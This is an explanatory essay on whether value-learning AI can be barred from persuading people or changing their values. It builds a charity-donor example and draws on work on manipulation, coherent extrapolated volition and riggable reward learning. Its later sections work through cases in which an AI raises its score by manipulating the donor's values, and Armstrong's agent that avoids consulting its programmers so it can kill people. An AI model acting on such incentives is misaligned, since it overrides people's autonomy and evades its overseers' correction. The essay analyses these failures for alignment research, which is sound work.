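# Can an AI be barred from persuading people and changing their values? What the answer means for value learning

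## What would it mean to rule out persuasion and value change?

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want. Designers have the AI infer what people value and act on that, instead of giving it a fixed goal. More ambitious versions aim at a person's idealised values, which are what she would value with more information and more careful reflection. An AI that could infer these would know a great deal about what changes a person's mind, and could use that knowledge to change it. Value learning might therefore seem to need an additional rule against manipulation, persuasion, or perhaps any change in people's values. These are different rules, and testing them on a single case helps to compare them.

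A donor gives away a fixed sum each year, 90 percent to a children's hospital and 10 percent to a charity that campaigns on behalf of caged hens. Unsure of this balance, she asks an AI far more capable than she is how to weigh animal welfare against human welfare. The AI can predict how each possible reply would change her giving. A summary of the research on what hens can feel would raise the hen charity's share to 30 percent. An argument that people owe more to one another than to animals would lower it to zero. Footage from inside a battery shed would raise it to 80 percent. If the AI declines to answer, the share stays at 10 percent. None of these replies contains a false statement, but the AI knowingly determines how she will divide the money whichever one it chooses, even if it declines to answer.

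### From instructions to idealised values

The simplest design would have the AI carry out the donor's instructions and leave her priorities to her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives reasons for wanting more than that. Following an instruction literally can defeat its purpose, as it did for King Midas. An agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. Acting on a person's intentions is an improvement, but intentions can rest on bad information, and a fast system will meet situations that nobody has formed intentions about.

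Designers might then turn to revealed preferences, the economists' term for preferences inferred from what people choose. But many different reward functions (numerical scores for how good each outcome is) fit the same behaviour, so an AI cannot identify the right one without contestable assumptions about how rational the person is. People also choose badly. They pick things that harm them, and some want to see others fail. They adjust what they want to their circumstances, too, and Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who reconcile themselves to deprivation because they have had little reason to hope for better.

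*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, for much the same reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, goes further and argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values but a poor direct target. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current methods for fine-tuning language models still treat preferences as homogeneous and static.

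Gabriel's next option is an AI that does what a person would want if she were rational and informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, is similar. This option is attractive in the donor's case because her one tenth may only reflect that she has never read about hens. But Gabriel adds a caution from David Hume that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any ends. The donor might learn all there is to know about hens and children and still not know how much each should count. An AI meant to act on her idealised values would then have to predict where her thinking would lead, and its own reply would be one of the influences on that thinking.

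### Persuasion, manipulation and counsel

Persuasion here means any communication that changes what someone believes, wants or does, whether or not the means are fair. The summary, the argument and the footage all persuade the donor. Counsel is acceptable influence, such as relevant information, explanation and honest argument. Manipulation is influence that is objectionable because of how it works on a person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a familiar distinction between rational persuasion, which is open about its goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, and manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. By this test, the summary looks like counsel, but the footage is harder to classify.

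Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what goes wrong in manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) sorts most of their answers into three accounts.

One account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case, if it worked the way people imagine. Everyday tactics almost never bypass reason so completely, so defenders of the account have loosened the test. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, but this excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. If any non-rational influence counts, the definition includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) provides the difficult case that matters most for the donor. Prompting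 an AI to guilt-trip someone into a charitable gift is manipulative, and the bypassing account explains why. But taking another person's word also bypasses conscious deliberation, and testimony is unlikely to count as manipulation. A donor who asks a far more capable AI what hens can feel will rely on testimony for most of what she learns.

On a second account, manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, which may be a false belief, a misplaced emotion, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello well but peer pressure badly, because adolescents who push a friend to smoke need not deceive him about anything. The account is also difficult to apply to the donor's case. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, an emotion is faulty when it is inappropriate to the situation, so anyone applying the test to the footage must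 already know how much pity a caged hen warrants, which is more or less what the donor was asking.

The third account treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. On this account, peer pressure and nagging are central cases of manipulation, but pure misdirection doesn't count, since a person can steer someone's attention without pressuring him. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure claim only that it is one way of manipulating people.

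Joining the accounts with an "or" covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Kenton and colleagues, defines manipulation by AI in roughly this way. A language agent manipulates a human, on their definition, if her response benefits the agent and has any of three causes: something bypassed her deliberation, she adopted a faulty mental state, or the agent put her under pressure. They do not require intent, and they suggest judging benefit by the agent's objective function, which developers often know. Other philosophers doubt that any definition will fit all the cases. Their doubt matters for whether a more capable AI would keep respecting the concept.

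An AI would not obviously avoid these problems by declining to answer the donor. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, which involves trying too hard or in the wrong ways to influence others. She also counts the opposite extreme, holding back potentially helpful advice, as a vice.

### Changes of belief, plan and value

A rule against changing people's values must distinguish those changes from other changes of mind. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) offers a starting point. In its account, values are what people really care about, preferences depend on their current understanding of the options, and goals are often strategies for pursuing a value.

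Suppose the donor already cares about suffering wherever it occurs. She learns from the research summary that hens suffer more than she had thought, and this new belief changes her plan from 10 percent to 30. What she cares about for its own sake stays the same. Suppose instead that she has always held a hen's pain to matter less than an equal pain in a child. After watching the footage, she no longer holds this, although she can name no fact that she did not know before. In this case one of her values has changed, even though she may transfer the same amount of money as in the first.

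In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss the same contrast as one between "derived" and "fundamental" preferences. They find it strange to say that someone's reward function has changed when only her beliefs about the world have. But they are pessimistic about separating the two in practice. They argue that existing methods learn how a person would rate outcomes in her present cognitive state, which mixes her preferences with her beliefs, her emotions and whether she has just had breakfast. The footage may well both inform the donor about conditions she had never pictured and change how much she minds them. If the AI cannot tell these effects apart, a rule against changing her values becomes a rule against changing whatever its learning method measures, including her beliefs.

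### Three things "off-limits" can mean

The strictest rule is a ban on effects: the AI must not change people's values, whatever the means. Values drift anyway, so the ban needs something to compare against, and Carroll and colleagues supply it. They compare the AI's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) with a do-nothing policy, π_noop. Let ξ^θ stand for the path that a person's cognitive state, and with it her way of evaluating outcomes, takes over time. The AI influences her if

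$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The AI has influenced the donor if the chances that she comes to evaluate things in a particular way differ from what they would have been had the AI done nothing. One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues examine requires these chances to be the same in both cases, and within that limit lets the AI satisfy her as well as it can.

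Under such a ban, the AI could explain to the donor how to claim tax relief on her gifts, as long as this didn't change her priorities. It could not show her the footage if that would change how much she minds a hen's pain, or send the argument about what people owe one another if that would shift her values the other way. Whether it could send the summary depends on whether the designers have found a way to disregard changes in belief. If so, the AI may send it as long as her underlying values stay where they would have been. If not, the ban rules out moving her from 10 to 30 percent.

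A ban on aims is looser, because the AI may affect people's values as long as it doesn't choose its actions in order to do so. An early rule of this kind comes from work on corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down without trying to influence them against it. Max Harms, who writes on corrigibility, quotes the rule from the 2015 paper that introduced the topic: the AI "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers".

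An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps explain why aims might matter even when effects are unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded subway car are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't make it permissible for Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the closing door to make him late for his interview. Similarly, any answer to the donor has to put something first, and whatever comes first may sway her. Under the ban on aims, the AI may not put the hens first in order to win her over to them. It could send her the summary, the argument, or both, and perhaps even the footage, as long as it chose them because they bear on her question and gave no weight to the 30, the zero or the 80. Two AIs could therefore send her the same words for different reasons, and only one of them would have broken the rule.

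The formal objective closest to such a ban in Carroll and colleagues' paper scores every outcome by the preferences the person had at the start. An AI trained on that objective gains nothing directly by giving the donor new preferences that are easier to satisfy.

The remaining possibility is an endorsement standard, which permits influence only if the person would approve of it under specified conditions. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse, for her actual situation, in "semi-ideal conditions". She is in these conditions for a choice if someone has presented her with all the publicly available information that bears on it and she has had enough time to deliberate, given how hard the choice is. Tarsney deliberately keeps the conditions modest, assuming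 that researchers could put real people in something close to them and see what they decide, but not that those people would reason well. He also does not let the AI's own view of the good determine what counts as manipulation, since that would allow the AI to exaggerate, for example, the psychological benefits of giving to charity.

Suppose the donor, with all the information and a few months to think, would endorse giving 40 percent to the hens, and would think a split worse the further it was from that. She starts 30 points away. The summary takes her to 30 percent, which is closer, so the AI may send it. The footage takes her to 80, further away than she started, so it counts as manipulative. The argument about what people owe one another also counts as manipulative, though it is honest, because on its own it leaves her at zero. A shorter clip that happened to leave her at 40 would be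 allowed, even if it worked entirely on her feelings. Tarsney accepts this sort of result. He objects to definitions based on bypassed deliberation because they depend on the process, and he thinks what matters is whether people end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection.

His definitions concern beliefs and choices. Applying them to values means asking whether the donor, in semi-ideal conditions, would approve of having come to care about hens in this way. Someone also has to decide that the donor in those conditions is the right judge. Carroll and colleagues consider a different group of judges, consisting of every self the donor might become.

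## Can an AI work out what people would value without persuading them?

Under an endorsement standard, someone has to find out what the person would approve of. An AI could send the donor the summary, listen to her objections, send her the argument about what people owe one another, and see where she settled, but each step would influence her. Alternatively, it could predict where she would settle and tell her nothing. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should make this kind of prediction for all of humanity and act on the result.

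### What the AI extrapolates

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred chooses A, but Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which he still wants B. A helper who knows where the diamond is could change Fred's mind by advising him to ask for B or by opening both boxes and letting him look. The helper could also give Fred what he wants without persuading him of anything, by handing him box B unasked or quietly moving the diamond into box A.

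Correcting Fred's belief about the boxes would hardly change him. But Yudkowsky wants to use people's volitions to answer much harder questions, such as what the code of a superintelligence should look like. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, he would need years of education to answer that, and might become someone his present self would not recognise. Extrapolation means predicting where this kind of growth would lead, and so what he would value. The AI combines a detailed model of Fred's mind with its own knowledge and estimates what he would think if he learned new information, reflected for a year, or spent fifty years growing up.

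Yudkowsky's definition, which he calls poetic, is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's about the box. Thinking faster covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week. Being more the people we wished we were excludes desires that we reject in ourselves. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve because he hates him, but says that Steve is a danger to others. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition.

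Modeling people as growing up together means including conversation, argument and the spread of ideas. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person each of us would become alone in a padded cell. The model may still leave out some influences. He suggests, for example, that people's extrapolated volition might not call for a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. The AI would model the donor as she would be if she had read the research on hens, thought about it for a long time, and argued about it with friends and strangers. The model therefore includes persuasion, even if nobody speaks to the real donor.

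### Disagreement and uncertainty

A prediction of what someone would want may have no single answer. Yudkowsky proposes three measures, which he describes as ad hoc, for such predictions. Spread is unpredictability, as when the most anyone can say is that you have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need a long education first, and at a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

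The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is the "coherent" part of the name. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, there might be an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Two days later he had second thoughts about building these rules into the first version of the AI, because they might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to undo.

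Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a wiki about AI alignment, applies the idea of coherence to animals. It argues that animal campaigners should not need to seize control of the AI. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority that strongly objected should be enough to prevent it. This would work through a parliament, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which delegates can use their limited influence on the issues they care about most. According to a note added in 2023, one version of this bargaining fails badly. If the fallback is to make a random person dictator, a 1 percent minority who would truly like to create a hell for everyone else can extract enormous concessions for not doing so.

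Yudkowsky insists that the AI must be able to conclude that humanity wants nothing in particular, since that may sometimes be true. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, and never force an answer from a method that has failed.

### Why the AI is not supposed to argue

The AI has to work out what people would conclude under improved conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise, rather than predict what they will in fact believe in a thousand years. Arbital gives two reasons against using that prediction. The AI's own behaviour would affect the answer, and if the AI did nothing, people might by then have tampered with their own brains and accidentally left themselves in a state of bliss.

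Yudkowsky would also keep the calculation private, because he guesses that people who disagreed with the result would be hurt if the AI argued with them or even showed its reasoning. He thinks people should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise they may one day have no way to answer a question except by asking their extrapolated volition. He writes that they need an AI that "will shut up and help". He is worried about epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs and values through her own reasoning, and thinks that even honest argument from such an AI would damage it.

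Arbital adds that inspecting the calculation could itself be dangerous, because the simulated future might contain material that hijacks the mind of anyone who looks at it. Both texts consider letting one person, whom Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, look at the outcome once and give a single yes or no.

If an AI doesn't tell people what it predicts they would value, they can't tell it where the prediction went wrong. Yudkowsky takes this problem seriously when the helper is human. He argues that friends should not extrapolate each other's wishes beyond the point of ready agreement, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering with others for those others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky thinks "different precautions apply" to an AI. These are mostly checks that the extrapolation works before anyone relies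 on it.

### From a fixed target to non-manipulation

An AI that has made its prediction in silence still has to act, and it might manipulate people then. Whether the proposal rules this out can be tested in steps. Let $s_0$ stand for the donor's mind as it is today and $V_{s_0}$ for the values that the AI extrapolates from it. The AI then picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[V_{s_0}(\text{outcome of } a)\right]$$

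which is the action with the best expected outcome by those values.

An AI can work out $V_{s_0}$ without influencing anyone, provided that it keeps the result to itself and that its model of the donor is not so detailed that the model is also a person. (Yudkowsky worries about this second condition, and about the biases that might result if the AI has to keep its models crude.) The target also stays fixed, because the AI judges every outcome by the values extrapolated from the donor as she is today. It therefore gains nothing by making her easier to satisfy, unlike an AI that is still learning its target from her behaviour. An AI that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences likewise gains nothing this way.

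But what the donor does with her money is part of the outcome. Suppose her idealised values favour giving 40 percent to the hens, and the AI loses a point for every percentage point by which she misses this. An honest summary would lead her to give 30 percent, and the AI would lose 10 points, while a message designed to make her feel guilty would lead her to give exactly 40, and the AI would lose none. The AI would therefore send the second message, because manipulation gets her closer to the target, even though the AI has no incentive to change the target itself.

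A prohibition requires the idealised donor herself to object to being manipulated. Say she minds it as much as she would mind missing her ideal split by $m$ points. The guilt trip then counts as a miss of $m$ points, so the AI sends the summary instead whenever $m$ is greater than 10. If the summary would have brought her only to 12 percent, though, $m$ would have to be greater than 28. With an objection of this kind, the AI will still manipulate her when that improves her giving enough. A ban follows only if she thinks that no improvement in her giving could justify manipulating her.

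Many people resent being manipulated, and more information and reflection probably wouldn't always change that. Yudkowsky says that the procedure takes account of people's wish for freedom, and he counts self-reliance and moral argument among the human things he wants to protect. But he refuses to write any rights into the procedure because, he says, at least three of any ten he listed would be wrong. The AI would therefore respect a rule against manipulation only if extrapolated humanity wanted one, and the donor's objection would be one among billions. He also thinks preventing something should take less agreement than doing it, which would help her if he kept that rule despite his second thoughts.

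A sufficiently powerful AI might not need to manipulate anyone. If it had access to the donor's bank account, it could redirect 30 percent of her gift without her noticing, much as the helper moved Fred's diamond. This would obey a rule against changing her mind, but she would probably find it worse than the guilt trip. Yudkowsky guesses that extrapolating people's values would show that they want the AI to provide emergency first aid and perhaps a few background rules for the world, and otherwise let them run their own lives.

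The target is also less fixed than the formula makes it look. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep options open and wait for people to decide, and he expects direct voting to take over once they have grown wise enough. Suppose the AI finds that the donor could decide either way about hens, and waits. Her decision then becomes part of the target, and the AI could influence that decision. Designers could prevent this by holding the AI to $s_0$ permanently, but it would then ignore anything she later worked out for herself.

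### What the imagined donor hears

So far we have taken $V_{s_0}$ as given. To compute it, the AI has to decide what the imagined donor reads, in what order, and who explains it to her. It faced the same choices when deciding how to reply to the real donor.

Philosophers described similar procedures long before anyone proposed giving one to an AI. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully and vividly informed version of that person, reasoning without error, would want the actual person to want in their present situation. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. He tried to keep persuasion out by excluding the prestige of a speaker, evaluative language, and rewards and punishments. After surveying evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify, Muehlhauser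 and Louie Helm later recommended theories of this kind for machine ethics.

Brandt's exclusions would rule out a guilt trip, but they do not determine whether the donor should picture the battery shed or the children's ward first, or how many times she should picture each.

In 1995, Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the sense required by what she called ideal-adviser theories. Knowing what a life is like means being able to appreciate it from the inside, and the traits that let someone appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. A person changed enough to appreciate every kind of life might have such a different character that it is unclear why the original person should take her advice.

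David Sobel raised four related difficulties. The adviser's opinions may change as she learns, leaving too many different opinions to follow. Comparing two lives seems to require having lived both, but living the first will affect how she experiences the second. Wiping her memory in between would leave her unable to compare them. And an adviser who had experienced perfection might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

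*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on whether such objections also apply to a single person's extrapolated volition, replies to Sobel by proposing a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of the person, starting at different times and developing along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky says this is the best model yet offered for the problem of too many voices, and that his 2004 essay had already called for a spread of possibilities. He thinks a computed volition need not forget anything. He traces the worry about death to people's tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. That tendency already makes their choices inconsistent, so any extrapolation would have to correct it. But he calls the effect of order "much thornier territory".

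A small calculation shows how much can depend on order. Place the donor on a scale from −1, where only humans matter to her, to +1, where only animals do, and let her start at 0. She hears six arguments, three for animals and three for humans, and is less impressionable each time, so that the $t$-th argument moves her by $1/2^t$. The numbers are invented. If the arguments for animals come first, she ends at

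$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18-\tfrac1{16}-\tfrac1{32}-\tfrac1{64}=+\tfrac{49}{64}$$

If the arguments for humans come first, she ends at −49/64. If she divides her gift in proportion to her position on the scale, the hens get about 88 percent in one case and about 12 percent in the other. She hears the same six arguments in both cases, and none of them has to contain a false statement.

This is path dependence, in which a conclusion depends on the order in which the arguments arrive. Alternating the sides doesn't eliminate it. If they take turns, she finishes at +21/64 when an argument for animals comes first and at −21/64 when an argument for humans does. The side that goes first wins in every possible order, because the first argument moves her by 32/64 and the other five together can move her by only 31/64. Giving her more arguments doesn't help either, because everything she could hear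 after the sixth would move her by at most another 1/64 in total.

Real people may be nothing like this donor. If she gave each argument a fixed weight regardless of when she heard it, order would make no difference. A defender of extrapolation can say that thinking for longer means coming to weigh arguments in that way, and this may be true for some people and some questions. But if the AI's model shows that she would still be swayed by whatever she heard first, designers who correct for it are replacing a prediction of her reasoning with their own idea of good reasoning.

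Yudkowsky's own remedy is for the AI to compute the range of possible outcomes and be cautious where it is wide. Half of the twenty possible orders leave the donor siding with the animals and half with the humans, so the AI would have to regard her volition about hens as unsettled and leave her gift alone. Arbital gives similar advice about someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could work out what he would ask for once he understood that his preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with how this was explained to him, the AI could do something simpler, such as letting him choose his own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

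This is a sensible way to avoid doing harm, and the AI can still help with many questions. For example, the donor would presumably want to avoid giving to a fraudulent charity whichever arguments she heard first. But the AI can't help with questions where strong, honest arguments support different answers, including hers.

Yudkowsky would let designers adjust the procedure a little to get a clear answer. They may vary how far they extrapolate and try two orders of evaluation (the order in which the AI settles questions such as which desires to count). A Last Judge should then check the result. Yudkowsky rules out a wide search for a procedure that gives a clear answer. Arbital warns that a project that needed a dozen attempts to define extrapolated volition would probably end up with the first answer whose remaining flaws were hidden.

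### Whether any extrapolation is privileged

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide which imagined course of reflection counts as the right one. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that there is a right one. He is sympathetic, though, to the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value, and had long treated something like it as his best guess.

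The view would be easy to apply to an AI whose goal, "maximise paperclips", was stored in a separate part of its code, since programmers could improve its knowledge without changing the goal. Human beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, so there is no separate set of values to leave unchanged. The idealising procedure has to produce a coherent set of values from this mixture, and according to the view, there is no independent truth to check the result against. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist might regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. It is unclear whether a fully informed version of her would have read it.

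A rule against influences that would have worked whatever their content would exclude an orator who can convince anyone of anything. But it would also exclude the influence of growing up somewhere, since people become attached to their home towns in much the same way and would have become attached to different ones had they grown up elsewhere. And it would miss some influences that look like brainwashing, perhaps including the novel, because they work through their content.

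Carlsmith considers three ways of picking out the right procedure. One is to use a standard that does not depend on the person, most obviously full information. But someone who knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, who prefers intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines to a field of happy puppies and cannot explain why. As Hume's caution implied, information alone also would not settle which of a person's conflicting ends should give way.

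They could instead appeal to the person's present views about how to reflect, which is roughly what Yudkowsky does when he says that the AI should extrapolate us as we wish it to. Those views may conflict, and they may be mistaken, since some people would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and shielded them from anything new.

The remaining possibility is to appeal to the views the person would have once idealised, but this is circular, and nearly any procedure can pass such a test. Someone who could brainwash you into loving paperclips could also make you approve of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky also saw this problem, and his answer is to start from the person as she is. The AI asks what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then what that wiser self would count as wisdom, and keeps track of how far it has come. This gives the process a definite starting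 point, but Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might settle into different stable results, each best by its own standard. He does not much mind, as long as the resulting world is good to live in.

That attitude is easier to defend for a practical proposal than for a theory of value. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that philosophers like Railton were trying to define a person's good, whereas Yudkowsky only needs a usable approximation. Carlsmith himself recommends some tolerance. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to spend its resources on eating bricks, so he can safely call that a mistake without choosing among them. Where those selves disagree, however, the designers' choice of procedure determines the outcome, as the first argument did for the imagined donor, and the rest of humanity may have to live with the result.

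### When values change without learning

The case for extrapolation is strongest when it corrects mistakes of fact. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky describes someone about to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. If the AI can separate the person's values from his beliefs, it can replace his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, run the decision again, and find that he wants water. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both failed to see that it can play very different roles. Correcting a factual belief seems to be a different role from deciding which future experiences should be allowed to change a person's values.

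*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a similar distinction. It accepts informed preferences as a partial solution when people change their minds because they have learned something or thought it through. But values also change through drift, deliberate efforts to become different, or transformative experiences. Some people take up an art form so that they will come to appreciate it, and others adapt to oppressive conditions. The paper argues that in such cases the later preferences are in no sense better informed or more rational than the earlier ones. An AI that follows people's current preferences instead of their informed ones risks shifting those current preferences in undesirable ways.

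Suppose the donor spends a year volunteering at a hen sanctuary and grows fond of the birds. She would say she had learned to see what matters about them, while her brother might say she had merely got attached. If the AI includes that year in its extrapolation, she will care a great deal about hens, but if it includes a year on the children's ward instead, she may not. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) describes a dilemma about people who set out to acquire new values. If the new values are continuous with the old ones, it is hard to see how the person has created a new self, and if they are not, it is hard to see how the change can be her own doing. An AI predicting the donor's year at the sanctuary faces the same dilemma when it has to decide whether the values she ends up with can represent the person she was at the start.

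A defender might adapt Yudkowsky's reply to Sobel about the effect of order. Yudkowsky says that he would think heroin a wonderful idea if he became addicted to it, but he does not want the AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. The AI should instead use his present values to evaluate the future experience, including the new desires that would come with it. In the donor's case, the AI would use her present values to determine whether her year with the hens counts as an education or as something closer to an addiction.

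This protects her from a good deal of manipulation inside the prediction, but it also makes her harder to surprise. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to go far enough to show which of today's normal practices would later horrify us, as slavery does now. Someone who sees little wrong with cages may need an experience like the sanctuary to become horrified by them, but, judging by her present values, she might well dismiss that experience as sentimental. The stricter the AI is about what may change the imagined donor, the closer its answer will stay to what she already thinks.

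Carlsmith responds by giving up the idea that an idealised self has authority over the actual one. He treats the many people he might become as possible advisers, and thinks his present self gets to decide which of them to listen to. The donor would then have to choose between the woman from the sanctuary and the woman from the ward. To choose, she would need to hear something about each, and an AI that told her would be having the conversation that Yudkowsky wanted it to avoid.

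## Why might an AI that learns people's values change them?

An AI that talks to the donor can learn what she values from her answers instead of having to predict them. But if its score depends on what she turns out to want, it can also raise that score by changing what she wants. A small calculation shows that an ordinary way of defining success can lead to this, even if nobody designs the AI to manipulate people.

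### An incentive in numbers

Suppose the donor has entrusted the AI with this year's money and will tell it next week how to spend it. She will want operations at the children's hospital (A) with probability 0.8 and hens moved out of cages (B) with probability 0.2. The money would pay for 4 operations or for rehousing 10 flocks. The AI scores one point for each operation if she says she wants A, or for each flock rehoused if she says she wants B.

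If the AI has to act before she answers, it should pay for the operations, which gives it an expected score of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If it waits for her answer and does as she asks, it can expect

$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 10 = 5.2$$

Learning what she wants is worth 2 points, which illustrates the case for value learning. But the AI also has the footage from the battery shed. If the footage is certain to make her want B, the AI can show it to her, rehouse the 10 flocks, and score 10.

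The footage is worth showing even if it might not work. If it persuades her with probability $q$ when she would otherwise have chosen the hospital, the expected score is $5.2 + 4.8q$. Footage that works one time in ten raises the expected score to 5.68.

This is a bad outcome by the values she would have had if the AI had left her alone. The rehoused flocks are worth 10 to her in the one case in five where she would have wanted them anyway, and nothing otherwise, so their expected value is only 2. She would have done better if the AI had paid for the operations without consulting her. The AI's score doesn't include this loss, because she is glad about the hens by the time she gives her answer.

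The AI has an incentive to change her values because it scores the result by the values she has after it has influenced her, and one of the things she might want is easier to provide than the other. If the money would buy 4 units of either, the AI would gain nothing from the footage.

### Avoiding the question

The same incentive can make an AI avoid learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. Suppose it has already worked out that they would say baking cakes. If it asks, it will value only cakes, so it will bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, so three deaths count at half weight and score 1.5. The agent therefore kills three people without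 asking, even though it knows what the programmers would say. If baking cakes had been easier than killing, it would have had a strong incentive to ask.

Armstrong looks for a remedy in the way that rational agents handle evidence. Someone who is 50 percent sure of a claim can expect a new observation to move her up or down, but she can't expect it to move her up on average. If she could, she should be more confident already. Armstrong asks for the same of values. Let $C(u)$ mean that $u$ is the correct set of values. Then for every candidate $u$ and every action $a$,

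$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(C(u) \mid a)\right] = P(C(u))$$

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". An AI that shows the donor the footage violates it, because the probability that she wants B rises from 0.2 to 1.

This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent will soon find out whether cakes or deaths are the easy option, and knows its programmers would say the harder one is right. Asking them leaves the two options equally probable for now, so the condition holds. But asking commits the agent to the harder option and lowers its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent still avoids asking. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn.

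### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a more general account for agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. A learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. Averaging the reward functions by these probabilities gives

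$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

The process is unriggable if the AI can't shift this average in expectation. More exactly, for any history so far, $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

has to be the same for every policy $\pi$ that the AI might follow, where $h$ ranges over complete histories and $\xi$ stands for the AI's beliefs about which environment it is in. In the donor's case, waiting for her answer gives $0.8R_A + 0.2R_B$, and showing her the footage gives $R_B$. These differ, so the process is riggable.

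A stricter property is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, $\mu$, and that the AI's actions do no more than reveal those facts. Formally, there must be some rule $\eta$ linking environments to reward functions such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The donor's case would meet this condition if she had written down her decision last month, sealed it in an envelope, and told the AI to follow it. The AI could still show her the footage, but that would not change what she had written. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point with envelopes. An instruction to maximise the reward that someone wrote down an hour ago is uninfluenceable, but if the reward will be written down an hour from now, the instruction is highly riggable because the AI can do the writing.

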